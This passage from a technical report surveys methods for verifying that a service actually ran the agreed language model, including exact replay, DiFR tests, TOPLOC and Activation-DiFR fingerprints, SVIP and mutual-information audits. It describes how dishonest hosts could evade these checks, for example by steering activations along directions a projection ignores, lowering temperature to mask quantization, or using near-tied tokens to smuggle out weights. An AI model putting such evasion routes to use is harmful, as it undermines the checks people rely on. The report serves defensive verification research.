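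Cooper and colleagues reduced this overhead by storing weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits inside the processor, just before the multiplication. Their matrix multiplications gave identical bits on all three types of GPU, and only one problem across all their benchmarks still produced different text. But they had not fixed the order of additions in attention. The logits were identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% in comparisons with the H100. This is good enough for reproducible text, but a verifier who hashed the activations would still reject honest runs.

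Using whole numbers also makes the order irrelevant, because they add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that does this and produces the same hash with one processor thread or sixteen. However, the host would have to run the whole-number version of the model instead of the usual floating-point one.

### Recording the conditions

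Cankaya proposes leaving the host's software unchanged and recording everything that affects the rounding: the GPU type, the exact weights, how the model is divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes often, so the host has little to add to its log. A verifier with the same hardware can then reproduce the run exactly, but it has to repeat the decode steps with the original batch sizes, so it presumably loses the speed advantage of checking the reply in a single prefill pass.

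The verifier may not need the same GPU. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round numbers, and used an ordinary processor to reproduce large matrix multiplications exactly. Cankaya extended the idea to an entire small model, Qwen3-4B. In one test of the attention computation with 4,000 tokens of input, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from the GPU. Emulating a GPU in software is slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors running continuously could audit even a very large service if the verifier checks only a random sample.

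Exact replay lets a verifier use rounding errors as evidence of tampering. Suppose a host secretly adds its own requests to a customer's batch to use the chips for unreported work. The larger batch can change the rounding of the customer's activations, so they may no longer match a replay with the reported batch size. A verifier who ignores small differences would miss the added requests.

The method has been demonstrated only on NVIDIA chips, and Cankaya's emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the type most leading models belong to. Hosts would also have to disclose any custom kernels, which may be trade secrets.

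### Testing for more than noise

Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will often have to tolerate some noise, because providers use different chips and software and customers want to compare them. Their paper on DiFR treats verification as a choice between two hypotheses:

- $H_0$: the host followed the specification, and any differences come from harmless numerical noise.
- $H_1$: the host departed from it, for example by using other weights, a lower precision or a different temperature.

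The verifier gives each token a score $s_i$ that measures how far the host's result is from the replayed one. A single token is usually weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over a batch of $n$ tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i > \tau$$

To set the threshold, the verifier first runs the specified model on trusted hardware and records the scores, which show how much honest runs vary. If the verifier sets the threshold at the value that 1% of honest batches exceed, the test will flag 1% of honest batches. This share is called the false-positive rate. A verifier who tests many batches will still flag some honest ones, so a flag should lead to further checks before anyone accuses the host.

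A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more altered batches. To evaluate a score without choosing a threshold, researchers try every threshold and plot the share of altered batches caught against the false-positive rate. The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a random altered batch scores higher than a random honest one. If three honest batches score 1, 2 and 3, and three altered ones score 2.5, 4 and 5, the altered batch scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A score that separates altered from honest batches perfectly has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues report the AUC for false-positive rates up to 1%, since a test that often flags honest hosts would be little use.

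### The DiFR experiments

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model answered 2,000 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of conversations, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They repeated this in nine configurations, which produced about a million tokens each:

| Group | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Reference | vLLM on one H200 GPU |
| Honest variant | vLLM on four H200s that share the work |
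| Honest variant | vLLM on one A100 |
| Honest variant | vLLM on four A100s that share the work |
| Honest variant | HuggingFace's software on one H200 |
| Altered | Weights quantized to 4 bits |
| Altered | Stored attention data (the KV cache) quantized to 8 bits |
| Altered | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
| Altered | Wrong random seed |

The reference used BF16, a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 50 and a fixed seed. Each altered configuration changed one thing and kept the reference's hardware. In a separate test, the researchers simulated a bug that ignored the model's logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32.

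The verifier replayed every answer in a single pass with the reference configuration. Karvonen and colleagues used half of the tokens to calibrate the test and the other half to evaluate it, with batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens. They also capped extreme scores so that a few outliers would not dominate the average. The choice of cap could change the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five, and the best cap depended on the alteration. For example, a higher cap worked better for rare bugs and a lower one for quantization. Because a real verifier does not know which alteration to expect, Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several versions of the test together.

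### Deciding which runs count as honest

If the verifier accepts several kinds of hardware and software, it has to pool their scores to set the threshold. For the two 8B models, pooling made almost no difference to token-based detection. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test still detected 4-bit weights, the quantized cache and a wrong seed, but the average score could not reliably separate honest runs from those with the smallest alterations, a temperature of 1.1 and the top-2 bug. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the host, it detected both alterations within a few thousand tokens. Giving more weight to rare, large differences also restored good performance on the pooled runs.

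The main results leave out HuggingFace's software, which Karvonen and colleagues had set up as an honest configuration. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it produced differences about as large as those from quantizing the cache to 8 bits, so accepting it would have meant accepting changes as large as a deliberate alteration. They report it separately, acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data whether such a difference is acceptable, and leave that decision to the user.

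They also suggest a simpler way to calibrate. The verifier can make a small change to the reference, such as quantizing the cache, and treat differences up to that size as harmless, rather than test every acceptable combination of chip and software. This is practical, but it lets every host quantize its cache. Any other threshold also allows some changes, even if nobody has worked out which ones.

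### What fits inside the tolerance

Badash and colleagues object that tolerances of this kind come without guarantees. Honest runs show how large accidental differences are, but a malicious host can choose its changes to do the most damage within the limit. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such a host could achieve. Its method sets a separate limit for each operator, a single step of the model such as one matrix multiplication.

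One kind of limit comes from mathematics. If a chip adds $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ one after another, and each addition has a relative rounding error of at most $u$, the computed total $\hat{s}$ differs from the exact total $s$ by at most

$$|\hat{s}-s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|$$

In 32-bit precision, $u$ is about 0.00000006, so the limit for 4,096 numbers is about 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. This limit assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If errors partly cancel, as they usually do, a limit of about 0.0015% holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

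Yao and colleagues also measured the differences directly by running 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU. They recorded the largest differences for each operator and tripled them as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the mathematical limits.

In a simulated attack, a host that knew all the limits adjusted the activations to make the model choose a particular wrong answer. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded in 6 to 13% of attempts under the worst-case limits and in up to 2.4% under the probabilistic ones. It never succeeded under the measured limits, which also produced no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model.

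The measured limits are clearly better, but this result doesn't rule out smaller manipulations. Yao and colleagues picked target tokens at random from the vocabulary, and in Qwen3-8B the targets' logits typically started about 20 points below the top token's. Even the failed attacks narrowed this gap by about 0.8 points on average, or by about 2 when the limits were three times as loose. Cooper and colleagues found gaps of less than 0.1 between the top two tokens at about 1% of positions in similar models. A host that can shift the gap by 0.8 could probably decide many of these near-ties, and so choose the wording at about five places in a 500-token reply.

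Yao and colleagues ran their models in 32-bit precision, where honest runs differ very little. Cooper and colleagues found that changing the GPU shifted the gap between the top two logits several thousand times as much in BF16 as in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier checking a host that uses BF16 therefore needs much wider limits, unless it can reproduce the host's rounding exactly.

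## Compressing activations into short fingerprints

Rounding differences rule out comparing ordinary hashes, so the verifier needs a fingerprint that changes only a little when the activations change a little. Computer scientists call a function with this property a locality-sensitive hash.

TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, computes such a fingerprint from the largest activations, while Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, uses random combinations of all the activations. Both methods still require the verifier to replay the run. Two others, SVIP and an audit based on mutual information, are designed to avoid the replay.

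### Why TOPLOC keeps the largest activations

Large activations have the smallest rounding errors relative to their size. Suppose a model computes an activation by subtracting 100 from another number, and rounding makes that number 100 in one run and 100.5 in the next. The activation is then 0 in one run and 0.5 in the other. If the model had added 100 instead, the activations would have been 200 and 200.5, which differ by only 0.25%. Numerical analysts call the subtraction case catastrophic cancellation, because the large numbers cancel and leave mostly rounding error.

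TOPLOC measures such differences using the way computers store numbers. A BF16 number consists of a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size, and a mantissa that places it between one power of two and the next. For example, 6.5 equals 1.625 × 2², so its exponent is 2 and its mantissa records the 0.625.

Ong and colleagues tested how stable large activations are in Llama 3.1 8B, whose final layer produces 4,096 activations per token. They compared the exponents from generation with those from replay at the 2,048th token of each of 2,000 replies. Among the 128 largest activations, 99.5% of the exponents matched, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096. In about 16,000 cases the stored exponents differed by 100 or more, which can happen when an activation is exactly zero in one run but not in the other. All but six of these cases were in the smaller half of the activations.

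For every 32 tokens the model generates, TOPLOC records only the 128 activations furthest from zero and their positions. It also makes one such record for the prompt.

### Encoding the values as a polynomial

Storing these activations directly would take six bytes each, four for the position and two for the value. TOPLOC avoids storing positions by finding a polynomial that gives the right value at each position. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a curve of the form $c_0 + c_1x + c_2x^2$. In the same way, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients, and the host stores only those coefficients.

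If the coefficients were ordinary decimals, rounding errors could corrupt the values. Ong and colleagues therefore read the 16 bits of each activation as a whole number and calculate modulo $m$, keeping only the remainder after division by $m$. This makes the arithmetic exact and ensures that every coefficient fits in two bytes. The positions are also reduced modulo $m$, so the host has to choose an $m$ that gives each of the 128 positions a different remainder. The examples published with Ong and colleagues' software use 65,497, a prime number.

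A small example uses three activations and $m = 11$. Suppose the largest activations are 8 at position 1, 9 at position 4 and 10 at position 13. Since 13 leaves a remainder of 2, the host needs a polynomial with $P(1) = 8$, $P(4) = 9$ and $P(2) = 10$. The solution is

$$P(x) = 8 + 10x + x^2 \pmod{11}$$

For instance, $P(4) = 8 + 40 + 16 = 64$, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. The host sends the verifier the modulus, 11, and the coefficients 8, 10 and 1.

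The verifier replays the run and finds its own three largest activations. Suppose they are in the same positions as the host's, with values of 8, 9 and 9. The polynomial gives 8, 9 and 10 there, so only the third value differs, by 1. If the host ran another model, the replay might give 10 at position 3, 9 at position 4 and 8 at position 6. The polynomial gives 3, 9 and 5 at these positions. The match at position 4 is a coincidence, and the values at positions 3 and 6, which the host did not select, are unrelated to the activations.

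For Llama 3.1 8B, raw storage of the final activations for 32 tokens would take

$$4{,}096 \times 2 \times 32 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes}$$

whereas the fingerprint needs two bytes for each coefficient and two for the modulus:

$$128 \times 2 + 2 = 258 \text{ bytes}$$

The fingerprint is about a thousand times smaller than the activations it compresses. Its size doesn't depend on the number of activations per layer, so the compression ratio is twice as high for Llama 3.1 70B, which has more of them. The 6.7-terabyte log calculated earlier for that model would shrink to about 3.3 gigabytes.

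### Comparing exponents and mantissas

The verifier compares each of its own 128 largest activations with the value that the polynomial gives at the same position. If the exponents differ, the verifier counts a mismatch. If they match, it records the difference between the mantissas, which in BF16 run from 0 to 127. It accepts the fingerprint if all three of these conditions hold:

- At most 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
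- The mean mantissa difference is at most 10.
- The median mantissa difference is at most 8.

These limits are loose. Almost 30% of the exponents can be wrong, and a mantissa difference of 10 changes a number by 4 to 8%. The limit on exponents has to be loose because of the cut-off at 128 values. Rounding can swap the 128th and 129th largest activations when they are almost equal. The verifier then looks up a position that the host did not select and gets an unrelated number.

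### What TOPLOC detected

Ong and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and INTELLECT-1. They then checked the replies using various combinations of GPUs and attention software. In the worst case, a fingerprint from an honest run had 28 exponent mismatches, even though generation and checking used the same attention software.

They also tested hidden instructions, some only four tokens long, and hosts that ran a different model from the agreed one:

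| Comparison | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest runs, highest | 28 |
| **Limit** | **38** |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos, lowest | 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty, lowest | 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement, lowest | 95 |
| Different model, lowest | 125 |

TOPLOC classified every run correctly. However, Ong and colleagues set the limits after seeing how much the honest runs differed, so it is unsurprising that those runs all passed. The gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence, although all the alterations were large.

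TOPLOC also detected hosts that used BF16 when they should have used 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit number has 16 more mantissa bits than a BF16 number, and those bits are all zeros when a BF16 result is converted to 32 bits. The smallest mean mantissa difference for these hosts was 27,892, above the limit of 256 for 32-bit runs.

The results were much weaker for FP8, an 8-bit format, which differed from BF16 by only a small margin in preliminary experiments. Ong and colleagues think TOPLOC may tell the two apart reliably only if the host and the verifier use the same hardware setup and attention software. This is a serious weakness because quantization is a common way to cut costs.

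Karvonen and colleagues blame TOPLOC's use of one set of limits for all models. When they calibrated TOPLOC's scores separately for each model, it detected 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens. The fingerprint itself therefore contains enough information to detect at least this degree of quantization.

A customer could also exploit the limits against an honest host. Ong and colleagues warn that someone might search for prompts that cause unusually many cancellations early in the computation. The errors could then build up over a long reply until the host failed the check.

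### Activation-DiFR's random projections

In Activation-DiFR, each number in the fingerprint depends on all the activations. The host and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random projection $P$, a grid of weights with $k$ rows and one column for each activation. For each row, they multiply every activation by its weight and add up the results. This reduces thousands of activations to a fingerprint of $k$ numbers.

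If the host's activations are $a$ and the replayed ones are $\hat{a}$, the two fingerprints and the distance between them are

$$f = Pa, \qquad \hat{f} = P\hat{a}, \qquad d = \lVert f - \hat{f} \rVert_2$$

The distance $d$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The host sends only $f$. The verifier computes $\hat{f}$ and $d$, averages the distances over several tokens, and compares the average with a threshold.

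Suppose a layer has four activations, (3, 1, −2, 4), and the projection has two rows, (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The fingerprint is (3, −2). If the replay gives (3.1, 1, −2, 3.9), its fingerprint is (3, −1.9), a distance of 0.1 from the original fingerprint. If the replay gives (1, 2, 0, 5), its fingerprint is (4, −3), a distance of about 1.4. The corresponding distances between the full lists of activations are about 0.14 and 3.2, so the fingerprints still show which replay is closer.

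The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) explains why this also works for very long lists. It shows that a random projection with enough rows shrinks all the distances between the lists in a set by roughly the same factor. The number of rows needed depends on the number of lists and how accurate the distances must be, but not on the length of the lists.

Karvonen and colleagues tested projections with only 2, 8 or 32 rows, which preserve individual distances only roughly. With eight rows, the squared distance is typically off by about half its true value. Averaging over several tokens reduces this error, but support for such short fingerprints comes more from experiments than from the lemma.

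Unlike TOPLOC, the method doesn't need to leave out small activations, because a change from 0 to 0.001 hardly affects the distance, even though it completely alters the exponent.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation-DiFR on the same honest and altered configurations as their token-based check. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. For the noisier Qwen3-30B-A3B, it needed about four tokens to detect 4-bit weights and up to 20 to detect 8-bit quantization of the stored attention data. Checking only the chosen tokens takes far more text, because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95% of the time.

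The 8-bit quantization was hardest to detect when the host ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and the verifier used an H200. In that setting, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999 from 32 tokens of text, while TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token. TOPLOC's usual fingerprint, at about 8 bytes per token, could not have reached 0.99. When both sides used an H200, Activation-DiFR needed only 0.28 bytes per token and TOPLOC 0.56, so matching the hardware saved far more data than changing the method.

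### What a projection misses

The host must know the projection to compute the fingerprint, so it can work out which changes the projection ignores. In the example with four activations, adding (2, 0, −2, 0) to them leaves the fingerprint unchanged at (3, −2). With 4,096 activations and eight rows, the projection misses changes in 4,088 of the 4,096 independent directions. A malicious host could steer the logged layer with a vector that the projection ignores. Karvonen and colleagues' altered configurations did not include such a host.

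*Training Witnesses* (2026), which describes a way to verify model training, assumes that an opponent will exploit this weakness. Its method applies projections to the model's parameters and also checks a random sample of parameters directly. A change that the projections miss must affect many parameters, so the random checks are more likely to find it.

The verifier could wait to reveal the seed until the host has committed to the full list of activations. The host would then have to store the full list until it received the seed, which would reduce the storage savings.

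### SVIP's trained networks and secret

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for customers who cannot run the model themselves and therefore cannot replay it. The check uses small neural networks that a trusted platform, such as a marketplace for computing power, trains in advance.

The host runs the agreed model on the customer's prompt and feeds the final activations into a small network, which compresses them to about 4 kilobytes. On their own computer, the customer runs a second network that turns the compressed activations into 128 numbers, and a third that computes another 128 numbers directly from the prompt. The platform trains the networks so that the two sets of numbers should be close only if the activations came from the agreed model.

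In a simple version of this scheme, the host could skip running the model and search for a 4-kilobyte result that gives the right answer. Sun and colleagues found that this attack worked 99.9% of the time. In the full version, the right answer also depends on a secret 48-bit string, which the platform gives to the customer. The host receives only an encoded form of the secret to combine with the activations, so it can't compute the right answer.

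Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 3.0% to 4.4% of requests to honest hosts, depending on the model. When the host used one of six smaller models instead, SVIP accepted at most 2.4% of requests. A customer can make both kinds of error very rare by combining the results of about 30 requests.

For Llama 2 13B, the check takes the customer 5.6 milliseconds per request, compared with 81 for a TOPLOC replay. The customer's networks need about 1.4 gigabytes of GPU memory, which many home computers have.

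Sun and colleagues also tested hosts that try to defeat the check. In one attack, the host trains a converter to make a cheap model's activations resemble the expensive model's. For Llama 2 13B, this succeeded less than half the time with up to 400 prompts collected under the same secret. In the other attack, the host poses as a customer to collect secrets and their encoded forms, then trains a network to decode new secrets. The network decoded none when trained on 10,000 pairs, but 60 to 92% when trained on a million, depending on the model. The platform therefore has to change the secret every 400 to 600 requests and retrain its networks after 200,000 secrets. Retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU.

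These experiments only test replacing a model with a much smaller one, so they do not show whether SVIP can detect quantization or edited weights. SVIP also checks only the activations for the prompt, so a host could run the agreed model on the prompt, pass the check, and then generate the reply with a cheaper model.

### Mutual information between layers

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information*, compare statistics of a model's layers with values recorded during training. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

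$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. A toss and a photograph of its result together have one bit, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Two separate tosses together have two bits, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

Each layer of a model keeps some information about the input and discards the rest, in a pattern that depends on the architecture and weights. The host saves copies of the model throughout training and runs each one on test data from a trusted auditor. The auditor calculates the mutual information between the input and each layer, and later also between neighbouring layers. It then fits a formula that predicts a copy's accuracy from these values.

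To check the service, the auditor collects compressed layer outputs for many customer requests and uses the formula to estimate the model's accuracy. The auditor then finds the saved copy with the closest accuracy and compares its values with the service's. If the distance between them is at most 0.3, the service gets a confidence score of 1. The score falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 2.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers and a small text classifier. They simulated a host that makes up the layer outputs by adding noise to the input, one that uses a model trained on other data, and one that uses a simpler model. They report a confidence score of 0 in every case and 1 for honest runs. (The values they print for the largest image classifier give about 0.1 for the invented outputs, which is still a clear failure.)

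Detecting invented outputs required comparing neighbouring layers. For one image classifier, the host adjusted the noise until the mutual information between the input and each layer almost exactly matched the record. But the mutual information between the last two recorded layers was 0.02 when it should have been 2.66, because the host had made up each layer's output separately instead of computing it from the previous layer's output.

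Mutual information describes a large set of inputs, so this method cannot check a single reply. Zhu and colleagues measured its running time on 5,000 inputs and acknowledge that auditing with little data is still unsolved. If a host altered only a few replies among thousands, the result would barely change.

### Costs and requirements

The four methods suit different verifiers:

| Method | Data from the host | What the verifier needs | Models tested | Alterations tested |
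|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The full model and hardware to replay it | Language models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | Other models, hidden prompts, lower precision |
| Activation-DiFR | Less than 1 to about 30 bytes per token | The full model, hardware to replay it and a shared seed | Language models, 8 to 30 billion parameters | 4-bit weights, 8-bit attention data |
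| SVIP | About 4 kilobytes per request | Two small networks and a secret from a trusted platform | Language models, 13 to 70 billion parameters | Much smaller models |
| Mutual information | Compressed outputs of several layers for many requests | Records from training | Image classifiers and a small text classifier | Invented outputs, other training data, simpler models |

Customers with an open-weight model and enough hardware can use TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR, as can developers checking their own servers. Activation-DiFR is better when quantization is the main concern, because it detects small changes with less data.

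SVIP and the mutual-information audit look more attractive for an outside auditor who cannot have the weights, but a trusted party has to train SVIP's networks on the secret model's activations. The mutual-information audit requires the developer's cooperation from training onwards and gives the auditor layer outputs, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge could expose private data. Its results on small classifiers are weak evidence about whether it would work for a large language model.

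### Hosts that adapt to the check

Most of these experiments involved accidental changes or changes a host might make to save money. The researchers usually didn't try to hide the changes from the check. Sun and colleagues' attacks on SVIP and Zhu and colleagues' invented layer outputs are exceptions.

A host that knows how TOPLOC works could hide a change in the activations that the fingerprint omits. For Llama 3.1 8B, each fingerprint contains only the 128 largest of the 131,072 final activations for 32 tokens. Altering the others would affect the reply without changing the fingerprint, as long as none of them became large enough to enter the top 128. A check on how the host chose the tokens might still expose the change.

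*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested TOPLOC and SVIP against changes designed to evade them, including noise in early layers, small weight edits and prompts with a few words swapped. TOPLOC detected about four-fifths of the changes and SVIP about two-thirds, whereas TOPLOC had detected every alteration in Ong and colleagues' main tests.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Baser and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which detected 96% of the changes. They also report that comparing raw activations detected none, which is hard to believe because the raw activations contain everything that TOPLOC uses. Their general finding is still plausible, because a fingerprint of the final layer can only reveal changes that affect the final activations by more than the tolerance.

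## Checking that the reply came from the logged computation

A host can generate a reply with a cheaper model or a hidden prompt, then run the text through the agreed model and log activations that match the replay.

This trick can save the host a lot of compute, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that the host gains little because it still has to run the correct model over the text. Prefill takes much less compute than decode. If prefill takes a quarter as much compute as decode, and the substitute model takes a tenth as much as the agreed one, the host uses about 35% of the compute it would need to generate the reply honestly.

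### Speculative decoding

Ong and colleagues call this trick "speculative decoding", but the term normally refers to a legitimate way of speeding up a model. A small draft model proposes a few tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of them in one pass. A random test then accepts or replaces each proposal so that the final text follows the large model's probabilities. This often makes generation two to three times as fast.

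*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated this way with about 9,200 from the large model alone and detected no difference in how often each token appeared. At temperature 0, the two methods gave identical replies to all five test prompts.

A dishonest host skips the acceptance test and keeps every token from the small model. The verifier has to check the tokens themselves to tell this host from an honest one.

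### Looking for improbable tokens

The simplest check is to compute the probability that the large model gives to each token in the reply. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in training a 32-billion-parameter model partly on text generated by strangers' computers. Most tokens have a probability near 1 when the large model generated the text. If a smaller model generated it, a second cluster appears near 0, because the smaller model sometimes picks tokens that the large one would almost never choose.

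The hosts also had a reason to stop early, since longer replies take more computation. Each reply therefore had to reach the maximum length or end with the token that marks the end of a text. The large model had to assign that token a probability above 0.1, so that a host could not add one wherever it liked.

These checks take little compute and need no cooperation over random numbers. However, a model could give many plausible replies to the same prompt, and a host can send whichever one it prefers without using any improbable tokens.

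### Repeating the random draw

If the verifier knows the seed, it can work out which of the plausible tokens the host should have drawn. Karvonen and colleagues call their version of this check Token-DiFR. It uses Gumbel-Max sampling, which vLLM and most other modern serving programs use because it runs efficiently on GPUs.

Gumbel-Max adds random noise to every logit and picks the token with the highest total. For each token $i$, the generator produces a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and the sampler computes

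$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i), \qquad z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit and $T$ the temperature. This particular kind of noise makes each token win with exactly the probability given by the sampling formula at the start of this report. Once the seed fixes the noise, however, no chance remains, and only one token can win.

Take the earlier example of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, at a temperature of 1. Suppose the seed produces the numbers 0.19, 0.80 and 0.51:

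| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B wins, although A would win 67% of the time over many seeds.

The verifier replays the prompt and the reply to get its own logits, adds the same noise and finds its own winner, $\hat{t}$. It then measures how far the host's token, $t^*$, falls short:

$$s = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

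If the host returned B, the score is 0. If it returned A, the score is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, and for C it is 2.1. Rounding differences of a few hundredths could not have changed the choice from B to A. But if B's noise had been 0.6, its total would have been 1.6, only 0.1 above A's. An honest host on another GPU might then have picked A, and the score of 0.1 would count only slightly against that host.

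If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter excludes a token, that token gets an infinite score. The verifier reduces this score to a fixed cap, then averages the scores over many tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was below 0.005 in every honest configuration, about 0.04 with 4-bit weights and 0.51 with the wrong seed.

The same idea works with other samplers. HuggingFace's software, for instance, lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. In the example, A covers the line from 0 to 0.67 and B from 0.67 to 0.91, so a random number of 0.70 selects B. The verifier can score a token by how far its segment lies from the random number.

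### How many tokens the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of an honest host's tokens match the verifier's exactly. The rate was about 99% for the two 8-billion-parameter models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it ranged from 99.9% on matching hardware to about 95% when the host used HuggingFace's software. Where the tokens differ, usually only two or three candidates are possible.

Most tokens also match when the host uses altered weights or the wrong seed. With 4-bit weights, 92 to 93% of tokens matched. With the wrong seed, 76 to 85% did, because at most positions one token is so probable that the noise rarely changes which token is chosen. A single match is therefore weak evidence, but counting mismatches over many tokens gives stronger evidence. In 300 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, a verifier would expect about three mismatches from an honest host and about 20 from one using 4-bit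 weights.

Detection was hardest for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the verifier accepted several kinds of hardware. These are the AUCs for false-positive rates of up to 1%, where 0.5 means guessing:

| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
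| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

The main result, an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, summarizes performance across all false-positive rates. A verifier who can tolerate few false alarms needs somewhat more text. Detecting 8-bit quantization of the stored attention data typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Most replies are shorter than that, so the verifier has to pool several, and the verdict then applies to the whole batch.

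Token-DiFR had mixed results on the simulated bug, which picked 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or the top 32. It detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B with modest amounts of text. In the mixed-hardware runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, its average score missed the top-2 version and did worse than a simpler measure on the top-32 version. When the researchers used only the most extreme 0.01% of scores, they detected the top-2 version perfectly from 10,000 tokens.

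Another remedy may be to count the tokens that the verifier's filters exclude. In the paper's tables, the filters excluded at most 0.12% of the host's tokens in honest vLLM runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 0.31% for the top-2 bug, 0.40% for the wrong temperature and 0.94% for the top-32 bug. Counting exclusions over a batch of 10,000 tokens would probably have exposed all three.

### Cross-entropy and the temperature

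The simpler measure was cross-entropy, which needs no seed. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over the reply, where $p$ is the probability that the verifier's model gives to each token. Improbable tokens raise the average. In the example, A contributes 0.41, B 1.41 and C 2.41.

A quantized model tends to pick tokens that are slightly less probable under the original model, which raises the cross-entropy. Lowering the temperature reduces the cross-entropy because the model picks more probable tokens. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a host that lowers the temperature to hide quantization. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average cross-entropy was 0.50 in the reference runs, 0.56 with 4-bit weights, and 0.46 with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.89. At that temperature, the cross-entropy test did little better than guessing.

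The adjusted average was slightly below the honest one, and the test flagged only averages that were too high. A test that also flagged low averages might have caught this host, but a finer adjustment of the temperature would defeat that test too.

The seeded score still works because it depends on which token appears at each position. Suppose the logits in the example occur twice, and the noise makes B win first and A second. A host that returns A and then B has the same cross-entropy as an honest host, 0.91, but gets a positive score at both positions. Lowering the temperature also changes how much the noise affects the choice of token, which causes more mismatches. The average score of the 4-bit Llama model rose from 0.04 to 0.05 after the adjustment.

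Cross-entropy is still useful as a second test because it detected the temperature of 1.1 in the mixed-hardware runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the average seeded score failed. But it needs roughly five to ten times as much text as the seeded score does to detect quantization. It also varies with the subject, since a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones.

### Agreeing on a seed

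The host must not pick the seed after seeing the prompt, because it could then generate several replies with different seeds and send the one it preferred, and every token would still pass. The customer can choose the seed instead, if the host's service accepts one and uses a sampling procedure that the verifier can copy.

Even with a fixed seed, the verifier has to accept more than one token when candidates are nearly tied, which leaves the host some freedom to choose. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes how an intruder could use this freedom to smuggle out a model's weights, hidden in ordinary replies. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a seeded check made the theft more than 200 times slower but could not rule it out.

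Customers don't need the seed if they set the temperature to 0, because sampling then adds no noise. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to test five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were closer to the 16-bit reference than those of a local copy with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow appeared to use 8-bit weights, as it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. This test is better at finding mistakes than fraud, because a malicious host could behave honestly at temperature 0 and cheat at other temperatures.

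Speculative decoding makes this check harder, even when the host uses it honestly, because it adds random choices. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this case, but they propose that the host record whether each token was an accepted draft token, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token added after it accepted all the draft tokens. The verifier would then run both the draft model and the large one.

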